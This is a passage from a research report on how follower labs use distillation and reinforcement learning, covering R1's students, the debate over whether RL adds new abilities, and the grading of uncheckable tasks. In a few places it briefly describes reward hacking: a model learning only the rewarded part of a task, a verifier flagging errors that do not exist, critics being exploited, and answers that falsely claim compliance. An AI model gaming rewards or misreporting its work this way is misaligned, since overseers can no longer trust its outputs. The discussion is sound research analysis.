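At first this made the model worse at mathematics, with an AIME score of 59.0%. A round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%. DeepSeek then had that version write several answers to each of many questions, and kept only the correct ones. Fine-tuning on these and other examples produced a model that scored 78.1%, higher than the predecessor whose filtered answers it had learned from. A final round of reinforcement learning brought R1 to 79.8%.

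R1 ended up only 1.9 points ahead of R1-Zero on the AIME, and it was behind on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA (71.5% against 75.8%). It gained much more on other tests, such as one of following exact instructions, where R1 scored 83.3% and R1-Zero 46.6%. For a model of this size, the distilled start mostly made the reasoning readable and the model useful for ordinary requests.

### The students of R1

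DeepSeek used the same 804,745 examples to train six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families. About 600,000 of the examples were solutions to reasoning problems, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek trained these students with supervised fine-tuning only. It notes that reinforcement learning could have improved them substantially, but it left that to other researchers.

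| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Earlier version of R1 that wrote the reasoning examples | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
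| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

Every student scored below R1 on every test. But their reasoning examples came from an earlier version of R1, so the usual comparison with R1 slightly understates how closely the best students matched their teacher. On the AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 7.2 points below R1 but only 1.4 points below the earlier version. On Codeforces, a programming competition site, the student was rated 1691 and the earlier version 1687.

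The last row of the table comes from a direct comparison of the two methods. DeepSeek's researchers gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no examples from R1. The distilled student, which learned from R1's examples without any reinforcement learning of its own, scored 25.6 points higher on the AIME and higher on all the other tests. A follower with a model of this size would get better results, with much less computing power, by first training on a stronger model's outputs. But R1 could supply its examples only because DeepSeek had already run reinforcement learning on a far larger model.

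DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond "the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. They did not test this directly, because they never combined distillation and reinforcement learning in a student model.

### Students with reinforcement learning of their own

DeepScaleR, from early 2025, started from the smallest of R1's distilled models, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers reported that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from about 29% to about 43%. This was a large gain for such a small model, but the new score was still little more than half of R1's.

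Chen, Yang and colleagues did the same with the 7- and 14-billion-parameter students, using about 49,000 mathematics problems and then 8,520 programming problems. As the model improved, they removed problems that it solved in more than six of 16 attempts, because a group of all-correct answers has no more to teach than a group of all-wrong ones. The results for the larger model were as follows:

| Test | R1's 14-billion-parameter student | After reinforcement learning | R1 |
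|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.7% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.2% | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.1% | 61.1% | 65.9% |

The student came close to R1's scores but did not exceed them on any of these tests. It outscored the 32- and 70-billion-parameter students on the 2024 AIME and in programming, so reinforcement learning helped more here than doubling the student's size. Training on mathematics alone had already raised its programming score by 5.8 points, which suggests it learned something more general than how to answer competition questions.

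R1's limits still affected this training indirectly. Chen, Yang and colleagues used R1 to screen their problems and dropped mathematics problems that it consistently failed, because many of these had garbled questions or wrong answers. They also dropped programming problems that R1 failed in all eight attempts. This was a sensible way to clean the data, but it left the student with little or no practice on problems that its teacher could not solve.

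The clearest case of a student overtaking R1 is Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which has 253 billion parameters. Nvidia made it by compressing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and fine-tuning the result on a large collection of examples, in which the mathematical, scientific and programming reasoning came from R1. For each mathematics problem, R1 wrote 16 solutions, and Nvidia discarded those with the wrong answer. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) gives the scores before and after reinforcement learning:

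| Test | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 66.4% | 76.0% | 71.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 74.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 60.4% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 60.6% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Arena-Hard (chat quality) | – | 87.0 | 92.0 |

After fine-tuning alone, the student scored below R1 on every test for which Nvidia gives both scores. Nvidia's researchers take this to confirm that distillation sets an upper bound on the student's performance. They then trained the student with GRPO on mathematics and science questions, using another model to check each answer against the known one. This took about 140,000 hours of H100 processor time, or roughly ten days on the 576 chips they used. Shorter rounds of training in instruction following and general helpfulness followed.

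Only the lead on GPQA is large enough to mean much. Nvidia used a 198-question version of the test, so the 4.5-point lead is about nine questions. The two AIME leads amount to less than one problem out of 30, and the researchers warn that such scores can vary a lot from run to run. They also chose among versions of the model partly by their scores on some of the reasoning tests, which tends to inflate the chosen version's scores. DeepSeek had reported 75% for R1 on the 2025 AIME, apparently using only half of that year's problems, and Nvidia's student would not have beaten that score.

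Even so, the order of events fits the theory. The student was behind R1 when trained only to imitate it, and moved ahead in science after training with a reward that did not depend on R1. But it was behind R1 in conversation and had not reached the frontier. OpenAI's o1 had already outscored R1 on the 2025 AIME in DeepSeek's own test, with 80%.

Nvidia's researchers also found that reinforcement learning worked better from an earlier fine-tuned version of the model than from versions with higher test scores. This may be because longer fine-tuning makes a model's answers more alike, and GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers to the same question.

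By 2026, researchers were also combining distillation and reinforcement learning in a single stage. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, trained only on mathematics, had higher single-attempt scores on two knowledge tests and LiveCodeBench with the combined method than with the other methods tested. These gains are over other ways of training the same student, so they do not show that the student surpassed its teacher. The 8-billion-parameter student that outscored Qwen3-30B-A3B is a better example from that year.

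### How much the distilled data contribute

Beren Millidge (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues in a June 2026 blog post that Chinese labs use distilled data mainly to get a model started, and that the large gains in capability come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. At that stage, he says, a teacher's answers don't help and can even do harm, because the model has to learn from what it would have written itself.

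Millidge accepts that reinforcement learning needs some initial success, but thinks a lab could get this without a teacher by repeatedly fine-tuning its model on the best of the model's own answers, much as Zelikman and colleagues did in 2022. This would use more computing power, but R1-Zero shows that a model can start without a teacher's examples. He thinks the first successes are rarely the bottleneck, and that it is harder to build a varied set of tasks that the model cannot cheat on and verifiers that make few mistakes, neither of which distilled reasoning supplies. Epoch AI likewise expects that labs with little computing power will still have to build such tasks and do the reinforcement learning themselves.

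Millidge's company also trains on other models' outputs, so he is not a neutral observer, but he has the practical experience to judge how labs use them. The published figures support some of his points more than others. R1-Zero got nearly all of its ability at competition mathematics from reinforcement learning, but Llama-Nemotron Ultra gained more from fine-tuning. Nvidia made it from Llama 3.1 405B, which solved none of the 2025 AIME problems. The student scored 60.4% after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added 12.1 points. On GPQA, fine-tuning added 23.0 points and reinforcement learning added 9.6. For a follower in early 2025, the distilled data could contribute much more than a starting push.

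That balance may have shifted since. In *How distillation is used today* (August 2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, says that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers accounted for far more of a model's improvement over its base before labs scaled up reinforcement learning. Now, he says, it is the start of a long process in which the lab generates and filters more examples and then trains the model extensively on its own attempts. He expects the teacher's share of the final performance to keep falling, but he doesn't measure that share, and a smaller share of a larger total could still be a big improvement.

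According to Lambert, labs typically fine-tune on about a million prompts with high-quality answers, and finding good prompts is often harder than getting the answers. The strongest model is frequently not the best teacher. OpenThoughts and Olmo, two open projects that publish their reasoning data and methods, have had great difficulty switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model often works better. Lambert also thinks Claude Fable 5 came too late to have taught Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. If he is right, a follower's progress depends less on access to the latest frontier model than people often assume.

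Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a lab moves into a new field. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American labs are far ahead. A follower could collect physics problems, have a frontier model answer them, and fine-tune its own model on the answers before starting its own reinforcement learning.

Millidge's alternative would also take the most computation here. Suppose a follower's model solves one in a thousand problems in a new field, and each attempt takes about 6,000 tokens, the average length of DeepSeek's mathematics examples. The follower would have to generate about six million tokens for every correct solution, compared with about 12,000 if it used a frontier model that solves half the problems. The gap narrows as the follower's model improves. At a success rate of 20%, it would need about 30,000 tokens per correct solution. A follower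 could therefore do without a teacher in fields where its model is already fairly good, but might still want one each time the frontier moves into a field where its model almost always fails.

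## 2025 to 2026: the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from answers it has written itself. Some researchers concluded that the method cannot add abilities and only makes a model's existing good answers more frequent, which is called sharpening. If they are right, a distilled follower could improve only until it reliably solved the problems it could already solve occasionally. Other researchers have trained models to solve problems those models had almost never solved before. The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves, but mainly by combining and strengthening skills it already has.

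### More reliable, but on fewer problems

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University started the dispute in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each model up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, most of them trained with GRPO. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

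The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained version when both had 128 attempts.

A model can improve on average while the range of problems it can solve shrinks. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of its attempts and another in 2%. Its average success rate is 11%, and with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem. Reinforcement learning tends to have this effect because it reinforces approaches that already succeed often.

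Yue and colleagues also found that a base model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that its trained version could. They found that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two problems.

The 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, while a version of the same base model trained with reinforcement learning did not. The comparison was uneven because the student had learned from a far larger model, but the result fits the idea that distillation can pass on new methods.

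If Yue and colleagues are right, a follower can widen its range only with a better base model or a teacher that already has the wider range. It could still beat that teacher on ordinary tests. If a teacher solves 60% of problems in one attempt, and its student solves 45% in one attempt but 80% within 256, sharpening alone could raise the student's single-attempt score above 60% and towards 80%. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra may have overtaken R1 on science questions in this way. But the teacher's owner could also sharpen the teacher, just as they could allow it extra attempts.

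### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random 1,024 times per problem would get the right answer at least once on about 64% of the problems, so a high pass@1024 does not prove mathematical ability.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a solution only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained one. When an 8-billion-parameter model checked the reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on easier tests, and on Minerva the trained model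 showed no improvement.

Yue and colleagues had foreseen this objection and themselves read some solutions to problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 24 of 25 problems had at least one sound solution, and on the AIME five of six did. Guessing therefore doesn't explain all of the base models' success, but six AIME problems are too few to show how much it explains. The automatic check covered many more solutions, but a small judge model could wrongly reject sound solutions because a base model's writing is untidy. Wen and colleagues inspected some of the rejected solutions and agreed with the rejections.

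Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests. Wen and colleagues compared R1's 7-billion-parameter student with a version that Nvidia had trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained version solved more problems on most of six editions of LiveCodeBench, even when both models had many attempts. A follower that adds reinforcement learning to a distilled model would be in the same position. But Yue and colleagues had tested a different model built on R1's 14-billion-parameter student, also on LiveCodeBench, and found the usual result that the starting model overtakes the trained one as attempts increase. The training recipe probably matters as much as the use of reinforcement learning itself.

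### How long to train, and on what

Nvidia's ProRL experiment, from May 2025, tested whether earlier studies had stopped training too soon. Its researchers trained R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The model learned to solve some types of puzzle that it had previously failed no matter how many attempts it was given. Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL researchers also acknowledged losses in pass@k. The results show that a student can gain abilities it lacked after distillation, but they don't show that it surpassed R1, which might have solved the same puzzles.

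Training for longer on a narrow set of problems can reduce the share of test problems a model solves when given many attempts. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes over the same set of about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

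They explain this by asking how much pass@k rises when the success rate $p$ on one problem rises slightly. The answer is

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

With $k=256$, this is about 198 for a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, and practically zero for one it solves once in eight. Ordinary training focuses mostly on problems with at least one success in a group of eight. This cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model forget rarer solutions to other problems.

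Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when all eight answers are wrong, so they used a reward that made every wrong answer less probable. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. On three other tests, the refined version only matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point.

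They also found that after ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though more problems went from solved to unsolved than the reverse. Such counts are hard to interpret, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. To tell a rare ability from a missing one, several groups used artificial tasks, where they controlled what the model had learned beforehand.

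### Combining skills the model already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that change a string of letters. One function might reverse the string and another might repeat its last letter, so applying both in turn changes "abc" to "cbaa". After the model had learned the functions separately, the researchers gave it reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them.

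The model learned to handle pairs of functions it had never seen together, and then chains of more than two. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Supervised training on the same data produced none of these gains, and neither did reinforcement learning on single functions. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such learning because they used tasks on which the base model already did well when given enough attempts.

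Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, controlled a model's whole training history by training it from scratch on simple rules for rewriting symbols. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers. After this training, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, roughly as Zelikman and colleagues had done, helped at first and then stalled.

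*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (February 2026) offers a theory of how sharpening could lead to results like these. It points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with the chain's length. If each of 20 steps succeeds 60% of the time, and a single failure spoils the answer, the model completes the chain about once in 27,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, it completes the chain about once in eight. The model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach, although it has learned no new kind of step.

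The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) also reports better chaining of steps, but classifies it as improving an existing strategy. The researchers taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model an unfamiliar arithmetic with eleven relabelled numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to do by working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest to do by working backwards.

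After supervised fine-tuning, models that had learned only one strategy and models that had learned a mixture of both all scored about 80%. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then separated them:

| Strategies in the fine-tuning examples | Accuracy on longer problems after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Forwards only | About 60% |
| Backwards only | About 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | At least 95% |

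The third model had learned which strategy suited which problem. No model developed the strategy that was missing from its examples. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same limit in mathematics. Reinforcement learning improved the skills that the model was trained on, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that needed a new solution strategy.

Studies of models' internal workings have not settled the dispute. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were negligible early in training and significant by the end, and interpreted them as new behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed the model's output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both findings could hold for the same model, since the two studies measured different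 things.

### A small amount of help from a teacher

These experiments suggest that a follower should learn from teacher solutions that use a variety of methods. One method may be enough to match the teacher's score, but several leave more options for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

Whether reinforcement learning works at all can also depend on how the model was trained beforehand. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four string functions in a row. Reinforcement learning alone left them below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combined functions raised accuracy to about 40% on one version of the task and 48% on another. Reinforcement learning then raised those figures to about 50% and 61%, with half as much training in total.

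Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get such a start from very little teacher data. They gave five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters 256 attempts at each training problem to find the problems each model could barely solve or just failed to solve. The model trained on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these, then underwent reinforcement learning. Three such rounds raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, the trained models solved 226, but they also failed 38 problems that the base models had solved.

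The size of this gain is doubtful because some of the starting scores are strangely low. One of the five models, a newer student of R1, scored 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt, although R1's original 7-billion-parameter student had scored 55.5% in DeepSeek's tests. Perhaps a length limit cut off many answers, in which case some of the "new" abilities may only be the ability to finish within that limit. The main comparison also lacks a model that received the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't separate the effect of the solutions from that of reinforcement learning.

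### Problems that no teacher had solved

No teacher has the solution to an open research problem, so a model cannot learn it from a teacher's outputs. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. The experiment that trained gpt-oss-120b on single research problems went further by changing the model's parameters during the search, and it also beat published records.

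These results refute the claim that a model can never produce anything better than its sources contained, but they don't refute Yue and colleagues, because an answer nobody has found before can still consist of steps the model already knew. The base model might have found it after a million attempts. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading closed models because their developers don't release the base versions. Most of the experiments on both sides used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not hold for much larger models with much longer training.

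The more encouraging example for a follower is gpt-oss-120b, because its weights are open and the extra training was cheap. But OpenAI had already paid for the base model, and it remains unclear whether a follower could get similar results across many subjects with a weaker base model and less computing power.

This would probably be hard on long tasks, because small differences in accuracy per step compound. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time for a leader's model and 97% for a follower's, and neither can repair a mistake. On a task of 100 steps, the leader succeeds in 37% of attempts and the follower in 4.8%, so the follower needs nearly eight times as many attempts for each success it can learn from. On a task of 200 steps, it needs about 59 times as many. The gap would be narrower if the models could notice and correct their errors. A follower can also avoid many of these attempts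 by training on the leader's solutions, but only for tasks the leader has already solved. For other tasks, it has to improve its accuracy on shorter ones first.

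## 2025 to 2026: tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically

Reinforcement learning let students overtake their teachers in mathematics and programming because the reward came from known answers or tests, not from the teacher. Essays, business strategies and choices of research topic can't be checked this way, so a person or a model has to judge them. If a follower lab uses the teacher as the judge, the teacher's judgment then limits how far the student can improve.

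### What a program can check

| Task | What a program can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Write a function that sorts a list | Whether the output is right on test inputs | Almost nothing |
| Write a proof in ordinary language | The final result, if there is one | Whether every step follows |
| Summarise a report for a newcomer in under 200 words | The word count | Whether the summary is accurate and clear |
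| Choose a lab's next research question | Nothing at the time | Almost everything |

Sorting a list is a checkable task, and choosing a research question is an uncheckable one. The proof and the summary are partly checkable.

Some tasks that can't be checked automatically still get an answer eventually, as when a company finds out after a few years whether its strategy worked. But GRPO, DeepSeek's training method, compares a group of attempts at the same task, and nobody can run a company 16 times from the same starting point. Luck also affects the outcome, so one success is weak evidence that the strategy was good.

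When only part of a task can be checked automatically, the model may learn only the part that earns a reward. If the reward for a summary depended on word count alone, nonsense of the right length would earn full marks. *Kimi K2* (2025), a paper by the Chinese lab Moonshot on its model of the same name, describes a mixed approach in which code checks requirements such as length, another model judges requirements that need interpretation, and a further check looks for answers in which the model falsely claims to have followed an instruction.

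### When the teacher is the judge

Suppose a follower trains its model, the student, to write essays using scores from a frontier model, the teacher. The student may learn to write better essays than the teacher normally does, because the teacher may give high scores to good arguments that it would rarely produce itself. But the training rewards whatever the teacher scores highest, so if the teacher overrates long, confident essays, the student learns to write them. The student is now limited by how well the teacher scores essays rather than how well it writes them, and the teacher's owner can use the same scoring to train its own model.

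A student might still judge better than the teacher whose scores it learned from, as in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments. But those students did worst at judging chatbot answers.

A follower can also pay people to judge answers. Millidge says his company prefers to distill from models, and he suspects the Chinese labs do too, because it is vastly cheaper and gives much of the same quality. That makes sense for a lab trying to catch up, but it leaves the lab dependent on a model's judgment on the tasks where it most needs independent judgment.

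### Judging better than writing

The cheapest judge is the student itself. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured when this works. If $J(f)$ is the average score of model $f$'s answers, and $J(f_g)$ is the average after judge $g$ has filtered them, the generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f).$$

A model can improve itself by this method only if the gap is positive when it judges its own answers. Suppose it answers correctly with probability $p$, and accepts its right answers with probability $a$ and its wrong ones with probability $b$. The share of accepted answers that are right is

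$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b},$$

which is higher than $p$ whenever $a$ is higher than $b$. The judge can therefore be quite poor. With $p=0.3$, $a=0.8$ and $b=0.4$, filtering raises accuracy from 30% to 46%, and the model can keep most of that gain by training on the answers it accepted.

The gains tend to stop quickly, though. Suppose half of the wrong answers in this example were obviously wrong, and the model always rejected them. The other half were convincing, and it accepted them as often as right answers. After one round of training, only the convincing errors remain, so $a$ and $b$ become equal and further rounds leave the model at 46%.

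Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, drawing 128 answers to each question and asking the model to judge every one. In mathematics, medium and large models could improve slightly on their own answers if they reasoned before judging. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, three ways of judging each gave gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three gave a gain of 3.7 points.

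The results for other tasks varied widely:

| Qwen2 model | Factual questions: accuracy | Gain from filtering | Small sudokus: accuracy | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

A model that gives the wrong author for a book can usually check its answer only against the same faulty memory. Sudokus are much easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest models benefited from checking their own solutions. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because the smaller models' training data included many examples of checking mathematics but not of checking sudokus.

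They also repeated the cycle of judging and training on school arithmetic. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, perhaps because the models rejected correct answers they rarely produced.

When one model judged another's output, the gap was larger if the judge was stronger and smaller if the writer was stronger. A follower would therefore gain more from using a frontier model as the judge than from using its own, but the benefit would shrink as its model improved, because the remaining mistakes would be harder to spot.

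### Where the improvement comes from

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept that self-training cannot create information. They argue that a model can still improve without outside information because self-training makes knowledge it already has easier to reach. They call this sharpening, the same word that researchers later used in the dispute over reinforcement learning.

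Their simplest example scores answers by the model's own probabilities. A model can easily compute how probable a given answer is, but finding the most probable answer can be very hard. Suppose an answer can begin with "yes" (probability 0.6) or "no" (0.4). After "yes" there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.06. After "no", one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. A model that picks the most likely token at each step starts with "yes" and misses this answer, which is six times as probable as any answer beginning with "yes".

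Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat picking the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning models on the selected answers preserved some of the benefit. The method needs a base model that already gives good answers a reasonable probability, although they prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can relax this condition. Like majority voting, the method fails when the most probable answer is wrong.

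### Models that set their own problems

Some developers have tried to keep self-training going by having the model write new problems as well as answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model wrote small programming puzzles, such as working out what a program prints or which input would produce a given output, and then tried to solve them. Running the code showed whether each solution was right, and this check supplied the reward. *Absolute Zero* reported that the model improved at both programming and mathematics without any problems written by people.

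*R-Zero* (2025) removed that outside check. Two copies of a model trained together, one posing mathematics problems and the other solving them. The solver's most common answer served as the correct one. The method improved several models over a few rounds, but as the problems got harder, the most common answer was wrong more often, so the solver trained on more of its own mistakes.

Self-play worked for so long in chess and Go because the rules determine the winner, however strong the players become. There is no such rule for judging business strategies written by two competing copies of a model.

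### Rubrics and self-criticism

A rubric splits the vague judgment of whether an answer is good into more specific ones. A developer asks a judge whether the answer addresses the question, supports its claims and avoids flattery. The judge may still be wrong on each point, but it has less room to reward general polish.

Moonshot used rubrics to train Kimi K2 on tasks such as creative writing. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a copy of the model acts as a critic, comparing the answers in pairs using the rubrics. Some rubrics describe the values Moonshot wants in an assistant, some are meant to prevent the model from exploiting the critic, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of request. Moonshot first fine-tuned the critic on a mix of open-source and in-house preference data.

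A fixed critic would become less useful as the model learned its weaknesses, so Moonshot kept training the critic on the model's attempts at checkable tasks. According to *Kimi K2*, this grounds the critic's more subjective judgments in verified results. That is plausible for skills that both kinds of task share, such as noticing a contradiction, but it is less clear how correct answers in algebra would teach a critic which of two short stories is more moving.

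In July 2025 Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open-weight models in the Chatbot Arena, based on more than 3,000 votes. People liked its answers, but the ranking reflects all of its training, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

### A trained grader for proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, the system that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, is the best example so far of turning a partly checkable task into one that a model can grade. Shao and colleagues began with 17,503 proof problems from a website for mathematics contests. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians gave a sample of them 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. DeepSeek then trained a verifier by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

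$$1-|s'-s|,$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is the mathematician's.

The verifier could earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while pointing to errors that did not exist. DeepSeek therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms, trained a second model to do the same, and added that model's score to the reward. The average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the second model itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the verifier's proof scores stayed the same.

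The proof writer also learned to grade its own proofs. Its reward weighted proof quality at 0.76 and the accuracy of the self-assessment at 0.24. For a fatally flawed proof, the model received 0.24 if it described the flaws accurately and nothing if it rated the proof perfect. Before this training, it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. DeepSeek got them by running the verifier many times on each proof. If the verifier has a 10% chance of catching a subtle error in one reading, it has a $1-0.9^{64}$, or 99.9%, chance of catching it at least once in 64 independent readings. The second model then checks whether the reported errors are real, which is easier than finding them. Repeated checking can therefore produce better labels than a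 single reading, and training on those labels improves the next verifier. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human graders, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

Having the verifier read a proof more times doesn't help if it misses the error every time. Nvidia's 2026 olympiad entry had this problem with two of its proofs. Shao and colleagues claim that their model outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school-level problems, but this deserves some caution because their own verifier did the grading. Human experts graded the contest results.

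A follower lab built this grader starting from human experts' judgments, so it did not depend on a frontier teacher to assess proofs. The same approach should work wherever experts mostly agree on what counts as an error, as they may in legal citations or accounting. It will be harder to apply to research taste, because experts often disagree about which questions are worth studying, and a grader trained on their average opinion would probably penalise unusual ideas.

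### Model collapse

Without any judge, repeated training on a model's own output can do lasting damage. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models, each on text written by the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and the later models' writing deteriorated badly. This is partly due to chance. A phrase that appears on average once in 1,000 passages has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and if it is absent, the next model cannot learn it.

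Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers usually keep their old data. When the researchers kept the original text and added each model's output to it, the deterioration stopped.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a model estimates an average from $N$ measurements with a variance of 1, and the next model sees only $N$ new numbers drawn around that estimate. Each round adds the same amount of random error, so after $n$ rounds the variance of the estimate is $n/N$. If each model keeps all the earlier numbers, the new ones make up only a share $1/n$ of the data in round $n$, and the variance is

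$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right)<\frac{1.65}{N}.$$

After ten rounds, the variance is $10/N$ in the first case and about $1.55/N$ in the second.

Model collapse is therefore only a minor obstacle for a follower, which can keep its human text and mix in a teacher's outputs. But in this example the estimate still gets slightly worse and never improves. To get an improvement, the developer has to select the better outputs. Song and colleagues list a reliable verifier among the most effective protections against collapse, but uncheckable tasks don't have one.

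### Claude as a grader

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a judge. DeepSeek's accounts had more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude. Some were requests to grade answers against rubrics, which according to Anthropic made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic does not say how many were of this type. Others were requests for step-by-step reasoning or for inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions.

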